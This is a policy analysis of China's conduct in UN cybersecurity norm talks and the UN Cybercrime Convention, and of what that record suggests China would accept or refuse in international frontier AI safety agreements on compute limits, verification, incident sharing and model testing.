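# What China's Conduct in Cyber Norm Talks Predicts for AI Safety Agreements

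## The UN cyber talks and what an AI safety agreement would contain

Governments have negotiated at the United Nations since 1998 over what states may do to one another through computer networks. Diplomats call this subject ICT (information and communications technology) security, and most other people call it cybersecurity. China has more than 25 years of experience in these talks, but it has been negotiating over artificial intelligence, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), only since 2023. The cyber talks therefore provide more evidence of which promises China makes and what becomes of them. This evidence can offer clues about an AI safety agreement if we are clear about what the cyber record consists of and what such an agreement would require of its parties.

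### The talks from 1998 to 2026

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda and wanted a binding treaty. James Lewis, a consultant to the UN's 2015 expert group, argues in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that Russia wanted to hold back American military use of a technology in which Russia was far behind. In December 1998 the UN General Assembly adopted a much milder resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), which invited governments to send in their views on the problem, on how to define its basic terms, and on whether international principles were advisable. The Assembly also put the item on the following year's agenda and has returned to the subject ever since.

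For the next two decades, Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) did most of the work. A GGE has 15 to 25 experts, each appointed by a government, who meet behind closed doors and can issue substantive conclusions only if none of them objects. The first GGE met in 2004 and 2005 and issued none. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, reports that the group's experts discussed whether their subject covered the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. Lewis attributes the failure to American opposition.

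The second group's 2010 report recommended a dialogue on norms and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps, such as contact lists, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. In 2013 a third group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace, and that a state's sovereignty extends to the ICT infrastructure on its territory.

In June 2015 the fourth group, made up of experts from 20 states including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. The Foreign Ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, first Fu Cong and then Wu Haitao, represented China. That December the General Assembly unanimously called on all UN members to be guided by the experts' report. Lewis calls the 11 norms the high-water mark of UN cyber negotiations, and no norms have been added since.

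A fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The General Assembly then set up two parallel bodies, a sixth GGE and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any member state could join. Both reached consensus in 2021. The GGE gave guidance on how to carry out the existing norms. The working group reaffirmed them, and its chair wrote a separate summary of proposals that had not won general agreement, including new legally binding obligations.

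A second OEWG met from December 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 3,210 statements by states over the group's 11 sessions. The group created a global directory of contact points, agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures, and on 11 July 2025 adopted a final report that provided for a permanent successor. The report was thinner than the chair's first draft. An analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes the cuts to the consensus rule, under which any single state can block a text. Even a broadly supported voluntary checklist for carrying out the 2015 norms was left for further discussion.

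The successor is the Global Mechanism, the first permanent UN forum on the subject, which also decides by consensus. It holds one plenary a year, runs two thematic groups (one on specific security challenges, one on helping states build capacity) and will hold a review conference every five years. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers the first plenary, which Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired from 20 to 24 July 2026. There was some argument over procedure. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that states no longer argue over what comes next, but they have also lost the expiring mandate that used to push them to agree.

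### The 11 norms

The norms appear in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). In shortened form, states should:

- (a) cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and to prevent harmful practices;
- (b) consider all relevant information when an incident occurs, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences;
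- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for ICT operations that break international law;
- (d) consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of ICTs;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression;
- (f) not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity, contrary to their obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public;
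- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to appropriate requests to curb malicious activity coming from their own territory;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, and seek to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions;
- (j) encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities and share information about remedies;
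- (k) not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad.

Four of these norms matter most for AI: (b) on attribution, (f) on critical infrastructure, (h) on helping other states and (j) on reporting vulnerabilities. The wording of each leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

Attribution means establishing and saying who carried out an operation. Norm (b) lists what a state should consider before doing so, but sets no standard of proof and names no one to apply one. The experts added elsewhere in the same document that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state, and that accusations against states "should be substantiated". An accused government can keep citing that line in its defense.

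Norm (f) bans damage and impairment but does not mention pre-positioning, which means quietly gaining access to a system such as a power grid in order to disrupt it later. Commentators interpret this omission differently. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, cites malware in adversaries' civilian infrastructure as an example of states ignoring the norms. Lewis proposes a new norm against planting such malware in peacetime, which would probably be unnecessary if the existing norm clearly covered it.

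Norm (h) applies only to "appropriate" requests, and it takes sovereignty into account when a state is asked to curb activity coming from its own territory. Norm (j) asks governments to encourage the reporting of security flaws but doesn't specify whom a company should report to, how fast, or whether the government may use the flaw in the meantime.

### Norms, political commitments and treaties

A voluntary norm sets out what the international community expects. The 2015 experts said that norms do not limit or prohibit anything international law otherwise permits, but give states a standard for judging each other's conduct. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), governments repeated that norms neither replace nor alter their binding obligations. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that when some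 delegations wanted to tie the use of commercial hacking tools to the norms, Russia and Iran resisted because they feared the link would make the norms look legally binding.

A political commitment has no legal force either, but particular governments make it to one another, often in a joint statement, so each knows who has promised what. Examples include the 2015 pledge between the United States and China on commercial cyber espionage and the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which a group of states agreed to restrain certain missile-related behaviour. Lewis reports that the regime's members rarely break its rules. He attributes this to their shared view of the danger and the intelligence they exchange about who is complying.

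A treaty creates obligations under international law and is harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state normally has no right to withdraw unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state can plead changed circumstances only if the change was unforeseen, removed an essential basis of its consent and radically transformed its remaining obligations. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

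Legal force and verification are separate, though people often confuse them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both bind their parties, but only the first provides for inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out. The missile regime is not binding, yet its members watch one another. The 11 cyber norms are not binding and have no agreed means of verification.

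Even a binding AI treaty might depend mainly on reputation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines China and the NATO states signing a cap on training that no party can physically stop another from breaking. Under those assumptions, a state's main reason to comply is the damage to its reputation if it is caught cheating. The same concern is supposed to make states follow the cyber norms, so how China has weighed it in cyberspace is relevant to a binding AI treaty as well as to a non-binding AI declaration.

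### What a frontier AI agreement might contain

The most detailed public draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is severe. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the ban would already cover models of its size. Governments would also restrict some research on AI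 algorithms, since better algorithms can make up for less computation.

Other proposals are more modest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it, that joint research on AI safety might succeed where other initiatives fail, and that bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums would be an important first step. An agreement could also cover only particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and not the training of general models.

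Any meaningful limit on AI raises the question of how to verify compliance, because a state that holds back while its rival cheats may end up at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that governments may therefore refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on everyone else's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

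Scher and colleagues would start with the hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and the United States and China could each also gather their own evidence. These terms would be demanding for any government, and the researchers concede that the political will for them does not yet exist.

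Incident sharing requires less of governments. An incident channel lets one government warn another of a serious AI accident or misuse, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control or has helped someone attack a hospital network. The cyber talks have already produced something similar. The UN's directory of contact points opened on 9 May 2024, and states use it to name officials whom others can reach when something goes wrong. The UN secretariat sends these officials a test message every six months to check whether they respond. Use of the directory is voluntary, and governments have agreed that technical requests made through it should be "factual and objective in nature".

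Most of the likely parts of an AI agreement look fairly similar to the cyber norms. A limit on training or use calls for restraint, as norm (f) does. An incident channel calls for states to disclose their own problems and respond to those of others, as norms (h) and (j) do. Verification is the exception. The closest equivalent in the cyber texts is the language on attribution, which covers how states should judge an accusation but gives nobody the right to inspect anything.

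### What a negotiating record can show

A record like China's can show what a state will sign, with whom, and whether it complies. One of these does not necessarily predict the others. A state that signs only what it already meant to do will comply perfectly, but its compliance would reveal almost nothing about whether it would accept a burdensome limit on its AI companies. Another might sign freely because nobody can check whether it complies. A third might honour a narrow deal with a rival that can retaliate while ignoring a broad one with 190 states that cannot.

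Evidence about what a state will sign comes from its signatures and ratifications, the drafts it sponsors, and the text it insists on removing, and these deserve different weights. Ratifying a treaty that requires changes at home is strong evidence. Proposing a treaty is weaker evidence, since a government can safely ask for one that it knows others will refuse. China is among the states the Stimson Center lists as pressing for a new binding cyber treaty. Joining a consensus falls in between. Consensus text contains only what every government could accept, so China's assent may mean real agreement or only that the text no longer constrained anybody.

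The useful evidence about a government's partners is its co-sponsors, the forums it prefers, and the deals it makes with adversaries. The 2015 UN expert group's report noted a code of conduct for information security proposed by China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. In the same report, China accepted norms that the United States had been promoting, according to Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report*. China's acceptance of those norms is the more valuable evidence because any serious frontier AI agreement would need both Washington and Beijing, although the list of like-minded sponsors better shows where China is comfortable.

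Whether a state keeps its word is the hardest thing to establish. It requires a commitment precise enough that a violation would be clear, evidence of the state's conduct afterward, some idea of its conduct before, and good reason to think the government was responsible. Cyber operations are covert, so a fall in detected attacks can mean restraint or better concealment, and much of the evidence comes from the accused state's rivals. Meyer thinks states in general have often ignored the norms, and Lewis thinks no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations. A Chinese intrusion into another country's power grid therefore has to be compared with what the United States and other capable states were doing in the same years before it can be treated as evidence about China in particular.

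## What China asks for in cyber and AI rules

China's requests in both fields start from what it calls cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs the networks, data and online activity on its own territory without outside interference. In its fullest account of the principle, a paper of December 2021, China claimed that every state has the right to choose its own path of cyber development and model of governance, take part in global rule-making as an equal, exercise jurisdiction over its networks and data, and defend them. It also said that no state may enter another's infrastructure without permission, spy on it electronically, help separatists there, or knowingly let others use its own territory for harmful operations. China regards sovereignty in cyberspace as binding law, so an unauthorised intrusion can be an internationally wrongful act. Taken literally, that would outlaw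 the electronic espionage that every major power conducts.

China also divides cyberspace into physical, logical, application and social layers and asserts state authority over each. The application layer includes the development and operation of software and the spread of online content. A large language model would fit there without any new legal theory, which helps explain how easily Chinese diplomats later extended the principle to AI.

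### From the codes of conduct to digital sovereignty

By 2021 China had been making similar requests for a decade. In September 2011 it joined Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in sending the UN a draft *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011), which contained 11 voluntary pledges for states. States that signed up would respect one another's sovereignty and social systems, refrain from hostile acts online, and not spread "information weapons". They would also help curb information that undermined another country's political, economic and social stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". People would be free to seek and share information within the limits of national law.

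*An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces the code to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping of China, Russia and Central Asian states whose members had signed their own information security agreement in 2009. In January 2015 the code's sponsors, by then including Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent the UN a revised version with 13 pledges. McKune's line-by-line comparison of the two drafts shows that the sponsors dropped references to the spiritual and cultural environment and to information weapons. They also replaced a reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though they mainly cited the clause that lists permissible restrictions on speech. They added a pledge not to use information and communications technologies to interfere in other states' internal affairs,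 and another that all states must play the same role in governing the internet.

McKune thinks the new wording removed an easy target for critics but kept the aim of winning international acceptance for the sponsors' existing controls on speech. The revised code still had nothing on privacy. She also found that China often cited the code as evidence of its good faith when others accused it of hacking. The General Assembly never adopted either version. In the revision, China and its partners changed phrases that had put off other governments but conceded nothing on sovereignty.

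Later submissions kept that core and added economic demands. In 2019 China told the first OEWG that states have a sovereign right to keep strict control of the internet for the sake of "social stability", as McCarthy reported in *Could China's strict cyber controls gain international acceptance?* A group of 27 countries responded by calling for a free and open cyberspace. In *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (2021), the Foreign Ministry asked that technology suppliers obey the law of the country where they operate and install no backdoors. It also asked governments to keep supply chains open and not to make their companies bring home data collected abroad.

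In *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, Chen and Gao (2024) draw on official documents and interviews with Chinese officials and scholars to argue that analysts who reduce China's position to sovereignty miss its other values. They judge China's ambition to remake cyber governance to be modest, since it prefers to work through existing forums. Voshell's (2022) master's thesis, *The Progression of Chinese Cyber Norms within the UN*, tracked China's preferred norms through successive UN reports. Voshell found that some had won acceptance, but that the key ones, on which the rest depend, had fallen far short.

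China submitted the newest version of its position, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), at the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026. At a Foreign Ministry press conference on 22 July 2026, spokesperson Lin Jian presented "digital sovereignty" as another important principle after cyber sovereignty. It includes the 2021 formula, now extended to AI, that states have the right to choose their own path of technological development. It adds a right to choose AI "technologies, products, and services", followed by the statement that "No country should be forced to take sides."

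A government could cite this right to buy Chinese models or chips over American objections, or to refuse them. In March 2025 Wang Lei, who coordinates cyber and digital affairs at the Foreign Ministry and led its delegation to the OEWG, complained that some countries were trying to ban the Chinese model DeepSeek without objective evidence (Wang (2025), in *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*). If digital sovereignty is read consistently, it also covers those bans, since they are choices about which AI products to use. But China can still object to any refusal it considers political by citing its long-standing demand that states handle data security in an "objective and evidence-based manner".

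### The dispute over existing international law

China accepts that at least some international law applies in cyberspace. According to the Hoover Institution, it stressed how hard it was to adapt existing law to cyberspace until it joined the 2013 GGE's consensus that the law applies there. Since then it has accepted the UN Charter's main principles: sovereign equality, no threat or use of force, peaceful settlement of disputes, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs.

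China has resisted spelling out how three further bodies of law apply in cyberspace. Self-defence, under Article 51 of the UN Charter, allows a state to use force against an armed attack. Countermeasures are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law, such as hacking back at an attacker's servers. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war fight, for example by forbidding attacks on civilians. According to EU Cyber Direct's summary of the Chinese position, it remains unclear exactly how these laws apply while states have no consensus on them. Because UN consensus requires China's agreement, Beijing can postpone the question for as long as it likes.

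The 2015 GGE avoided the problem through careful drafting. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), its experts did not name the right of self-defence, but they recalled that the Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes Article 51. They noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming international humanitarian law. Western experts in the next group wanted the three subjects stated openly, and its 25 members finished in June 2017 without a report.

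Michele Markoff, the State Department official who represented the United States, blamed a few participants. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (2017), she concluded that states unwilling to affirm these rules believe they are free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

China's part in the breakdown is less certain than most accounts suggest. *Back to Square One?*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, names Russia, China and Cuba as the opponents. An article by lawyers in Just Security states as fact only that Cuba objected, and says Russia and China "reportedly" did too. Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, relates two stories then circulating. In one, the experts had settled about 95 percent of the text before Cuba refused at the last moment. In the other, the United States, Russia and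 China saw conflict in cyberspace so differently that the talks were bound to fail. *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a paper from the European Society of International Law, lists Cuba, Russia and the United States as having published their experts' explanations, but not China.

The best evidence of China's reasons is therefore a speech from two years later, *Intervention by Counselor Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation* (Wang, 2019). Wang argued that confirming that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace would amount to writing rules of engagement, and that diplomats had not come to the UN "to issue a legal certificate for cyber wars". He also objected that civilians and soldiers both take part in cyber conflicts, the damage is hard to see and measure, and attacks are hard to trace, which would make it difficult for a state to tell wartime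 from peacetime or decide what counts as an armed attack. His main worry was that technologically strong powers would use the right of self-defence as a pretext for attacking others.

The Western reply, as the Just Security lawyers put it, is that this confuses whether a war is legal with how states must fight it. Humanitarian law applies whoever started the war and whether or not the war is legal, so applying it cannot make a war legitimate. The International Court of Justice has held that the Charter's rules on force apply regardless of the weapon. Attribution is a problem of fact and does not change the rules, and a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong party has itself broken the law. Some non-Western countries now give the same reply. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Switzerland spoke for 33 countries, including Brazil,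 Egypt, Ghana and Mexico, and said that applying humanitarian law does not increase the risk of armed conflict in cyberspace, while failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected.

The reply is convincing on humanitarian law, which only restrains the parties. It is weaker on self-defence and countermeasures, because those rules let a victim act against its attacker, and the victim decides, at least at first, who that attacker is. A government that expects to be accused has an obvious reason not to endorse these rules. Markoff says such governments want a free hand for themselves. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia and China feared that the United States would use the clauses to justify retaliation. Either motive would have led to the same refusal, and the public record is not enough to distinguish between them.

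In 2021 China accepted more than it had in 2017. The sixth GGE's consensus report, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021), refers to international humanitarian law, but limits it to armed conflict and adds that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. The text thus included China's objection, and China's expert joined the consensus. The Foreign Ministry's position paper that October still called for "prudence" on humanitarian law.

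By March 2025 Wang was again urging caution. He also opposed proposals to invite legal experts and to discuss how the law would apply in specific scenarios, saying this would burden developing countries and belonged in "university law school classrooms". The objection doesn't seem to reflect what small states want. At the July 2026 plenary, Kiribati, which sent three people, asked for scenario exercises because they are a good way to train officials like its own.

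The OEWG's final report of July 2025 suited China better than the 2021 GGE text. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, reports that the chair removed previously agreed wording on international law, along with a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. The Swiss-led group called the loss of explicit language on humanitarian law especially regrettable. Other states also had objections, so China was not solely responsible for the cut.

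### What carried over into the AI texts

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about infrastructure, data, industrial uses and help for developing countries, and safety is one item among many. Much of what China asks for in these documents and in the 2026 position paper comes from its cyber diplomacy.

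| Request | Cyber version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Own path | Each state chooses its path of cyber development (2021) | Each state chooses its path of AI development and its AI products (2026) |
| Non-interference | No use of ICTs to interfere in other states' internal affairs (2015) | No use of AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs or social order (2023) |
| Suppliers | Companies obey the law of the state where they operate (2021) | AI providers respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply (2023) |
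| Dominance | No use of technological advantages to undermine others' control of their ICTs (2011) | No monopolies or exclusive groups that obstruct others' AI development (2023) |
| Forum | A leading role for the UN in making norms (2011) | Talks within the UN on an international body to govern AI (2023) |

Model testing has no real counterpart in the cyber texts. In its 2023 initiative, China asked governments to set up testing and assessment based on levels of AI risk. Its 2025 plan included similar testing and the sharing of information about threats. In the 2026 paper, China made the request international, saying that countries should promote "global standards and system for testing and assessing the risk levels" of large models. This is a step towards the sort of rule a frontier AI agreement would need, but China has not specified who would run the tests, whether testers could examine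 a model's internal workings, or what would happen to a model that failed.

China paired its demand for global standards with a complaint about who sets the rules now. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, Wang (2026) told a UNIDIR conference in Geneva that an American company had recently released a model with exceptional offensive and defensive cyber abilities, but had let only a small group of companies and institutions test it. He didn't name the company, though the description fits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Wang said he was more concerned about how the United States managed the model's risks than about the model's abilities. He argued that the arrangement replaced national rules with corporate ones and global governance with "small-circle governance", and that it endangered every country's networks. China made the same complaint in the July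 position paper, adding that no country should impose rules on others unilaterally.

Much of this criticism is old. China has long objected to the private sector's role in running the internet, and in 2025 Wang warned against using confidence-building measures to assemble "small circles". His objection to a single company deciding who may use a dangerous model is new. He has a point, since other governments had no say in a release that could affect their power grids and banks. But a limited release also keeps the model away from attackers, and he didn't explain who should get access under common rules. He proposed appropriate guardrails for frontier models, adding AI to the agenda of the Global Mechanism's thematic group on security challenges, and cyber dialogue with the United States.

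### Clauses China would want or refuse

China's wording on sovereignty has hardly changed in 15 years, so the safest prediction is that it would want any AI agreement to affirm sovereignty, non-interference and each state's right to choose its own AI path. The United States could accept most of this easily, since it accepted similar language on sovereignty in the 2013 and 2015 GGE reports. A right to choose AI products would be harder to accept. Combined with China's demand for open supply chains, it is an argument against American export controls on chips, so Washington would probably resist it. China would also ask for help for developing countries and for a link to the UN, even though it has backed a body of its own, WAICO.

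China would probably refuse clauses that set out what one party may do when it decides that another has cheated. It objected to language on self-defence and countermeasures in the cyber talks for this reason. It would object more strongly to a text that let members disrupt an illegal training run by cyber operations or force, because the target might be a Chinese data centre. China would be more comfortable with a plain prohibition that left violations to consultation, or to the Security Council, where it has a veto. It might accept rules on military uses of AI if the text also said, as the 2021 cyber text did, that such rules do not legitimise conflict. China would likely treat clauses on free expression or privacy as the sponsors of the 2015 code did, when they stressed the permitted restrictions on free expression and left out privacy.

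China would most likely support common testing standards that each government applies to its own companies. It would object to standards written by American developers or by a few allied governments' testing institutes. This prediction is less certain than the others because China's call for a global testing system is recent and short on detail. China claims jurisdiction over the development and operation of software, which suggests that it would not readily let foreigners test Chinese models before release. Agreeing to such tests would depart from its cyber record on the point that matters most for an AI agreement.

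## Binding treaties: what China has accepted and what it has only asked for

China signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 25 October 2025, the day it opened for signature. It has also asked for years for a treaty on what states themselves may do in cyberspace, but governments have never begun to negotiate one. The cybercrime convention is the better guide to how China handles a binding treaty, because China had to bargain over its wording and did not get everything it wanted.

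### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia began the process in 2019 with a General Assembly resolution that passed by 79 votes to 60. Western governments opposed it because they wanted more countries to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. The new committee could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, whereas any government could block one in the UN talks on state behaviour. The General Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024.

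The convention places three main duties on its parties, one of which is to make certain acts crimes in their own law. The text published by the United Nations (2024) lists hacking into a system, intercepting private data, damaging data or systems, computer-related forgery, theft and fraud, sexual offences against children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds.

Parties must also be able to collect electronic evidence of any criminal offence. They must share it with one another when it concerns a listed offence or any "serious crime", meaning one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. This would include evidence of a murder stored on somebody's phone.

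Finally, they must help each other's investigators, but a state may refuse if a request would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, or if the act under investigation is not a crime under its own law. It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

All of this concerns criminals and the police who pursue them. The convention does not limit what a government's own hackers may do to another country.

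### What China won and lost

In *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty*, the fullest study of China's part in the talks, Zhang and Creemers (2024) compared Chinese legal writing with the committee's negotiating drafts six months before the final text. They conclude that China mainly wanted a UN treaty to exist and cared less about particular clauses. China had not helped write the Budapest Convention and saw its spread as a threat to a world order centred on the UN, though Chinese scholars often praised the Convention's drafting.

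Chinese scholars did object to one article of the Budapest Convention. Article 32b lets police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if whoever controls the data consents. The scholars regard this as a breach of sovereignty and a possible loophole for espionage. The UN convention contains no such permission, and its Article 5 bars a state from exercising powers in a foreign country that the foreign country's law reserves for its own authorities. China thus got what it wanted on sovereignty, which Zhang and Creemers had identified as its likely red line.

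The final text is also close to China's position on evidence. At the April 2023 session, governments disagreed over which crimes the duty to assist should cover. Russia, Japan, Brazil and others wanted it to cover any criminal offence. Only China backed limiting it to the convention's own offences plus serious crimes. The preamble also mentions technology transfer to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms", which China supported and the United States and several European governments had resisted.

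China lost most of the argument over which acts to criminalise. It wanted a long list of ordinary crimes that people now commit online, because such crimes account for many of its cybercrime convictions. According to its court statistics, fraud made up 32 percent of those convictions between 2016 and 2018, and online gambling another 10 percent. The convention covers fraud but not gambling. It also leaves out a Chinese-backed offence of "acts threatening public safety", which Zhang and Creemers thought open to abuse and more politically motivated.

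Zhang and Creemers also measured how isolated this position was, using a program that scores position papers by their vocabulary on a scale from Russia's paper to the EU's. On criminal offences, almost every government that had submitted a paper, including Brazil, India and South Africa, scored closer to the EU. Word counts are a crude measure of policy, and China had no score of its own because it had signed Russia's paper. But the final list of offences was much closer to the EU's than to Russia's.

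China was more flexible in the negotiations than that joint paper suggests. Its delegates did not co-sponsor Russia's articles on extremism and subversion, and they usually proposed amending clauses they disliked rather than deleting them. Zhang and Creemers suspect that China made some of its late proposals for new crimes in order to trade them for concessions on jurisdiction or on grounds for refusal. China eventually signed a treaty narrower than it had wanted.

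### The human rights objection

Critics of the convention object most to its definition of "serious crime", which depends on the length of the sentence rather than the nature of the act. A government that jails people for five years for insulting its leaders could use the convention to ask another country for a critic's emails.

Defenders reply that no state has to comply with such a request. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience and peaceful assembly. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran forced votes in the closing session to remove several human rights safeguards and lost every vote. Digital Watch reported that Russia complained the text was oversaturated with such provisions and that states could exploit them to refuse cooperation. The complaint suggests that the safeguards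 have some force.

However, these safeguards protect people only if the government that receives the request wants to use them. Germany can refuse a request for a dissident's messages, but two governments that both imprison dissidents can cooperate under the convention. They could cooperate before, but the convention makes cooperation easier and gives it the UN's approval.

China took a middle position on these clauses. Russia, Iran, Singapore and others wanted to delete the article on safeguards for police powers. China instead proposed cutting the references to privacy and specific rights, leaving a general reference to domestic law and each state's existing human rights obligations. Article 6 is more explicit than China's proposal, but China still signed the treaty. Zhang and Creemers had predicted that China, though it preferred fewer safeguards, was unlikely to reject the treaty over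 any single one.

### Ratification and the proposed protocol

Signing a treaty commits a state to fairly little until it ratifies. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December 2026 but only three ratifications. The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The signatories include the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States.

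Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. China has not, and neither has Russia, which originally asked for the treaty. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026) reports that the Russian parliament is to receive the convention by the end of 2026 and that Russia will ratify it with reservations.

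A state can use those reservations to drop parts of a binding treaty. All three ratifying states opted out of the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three articles on sexual offences. China opted out of the equivalent court clauses when it ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption, so it will very likely do the same here.

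Governments are discussing a protocol that would add crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention and will meet on it in January 2027. China's August 2026 proposal revives much of what it failed to get into the convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that the proposal covers terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property. It would also criminalize intentionally spreading false information using AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services.

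That offence is a binding rule about AI and a good indication of what China has in mind. It would punish people who misuse the technology, and each government would decide what counts as false. Russia's draft is broader and includes "extremism" and offences involving historical content. The EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand want states to show first that existing law leaves a gap. The United States called the talks premature because the convention itself is untested, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*.

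### The treaty on state conduct

A treaty on state conduct, by contrast, would bind the governments that sign it as well as their criminals. Russia published an outline of one in April 2023, a concept for a UN convention on international information security. Its co-sponsors included Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria but apparently not China.

China supports the general idea of binding obligations. In July 2025, China and ten other states, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, expressed regret in a joint statement that the OEWG's final report did so little towards "legally-binding obligations". The statement, which appears in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), does not mention Russia's convention. Russia mentions it in its own statement, where it also argues that the cybercrime convention proves existing law is not enough.

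The two governments also differed in that month's negotiations. Russia wanted the 11 voluntary norms to become legally binding, while China asked only for a balance between carrying out existing norms and developing new ones, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). NAIIS, a Russian information security association, reported that Russia was still pressing for binding agreements a year later, at the Global Mechanism's first plenary. China seems content to let Russia do the drafting and take the criticism, which Zhang and Creemers describe as a habit of China's in cyber diplomacy.

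Wang made China's argument for new rules before the OEWG's final session in July 2025. He compared two ways in which governments have reviewed arms agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created rules where none had existed, and its review conferences then worked to implement and strengthen them. The UN's programme against the illicit trade in small arms began from a consensus that the trade was bad, so governments only had to act on that consensus. He argued that the cyber process resembles the treaty because it built its framework "from scratch", so the new forum must keep developing the framework as well as applying it.

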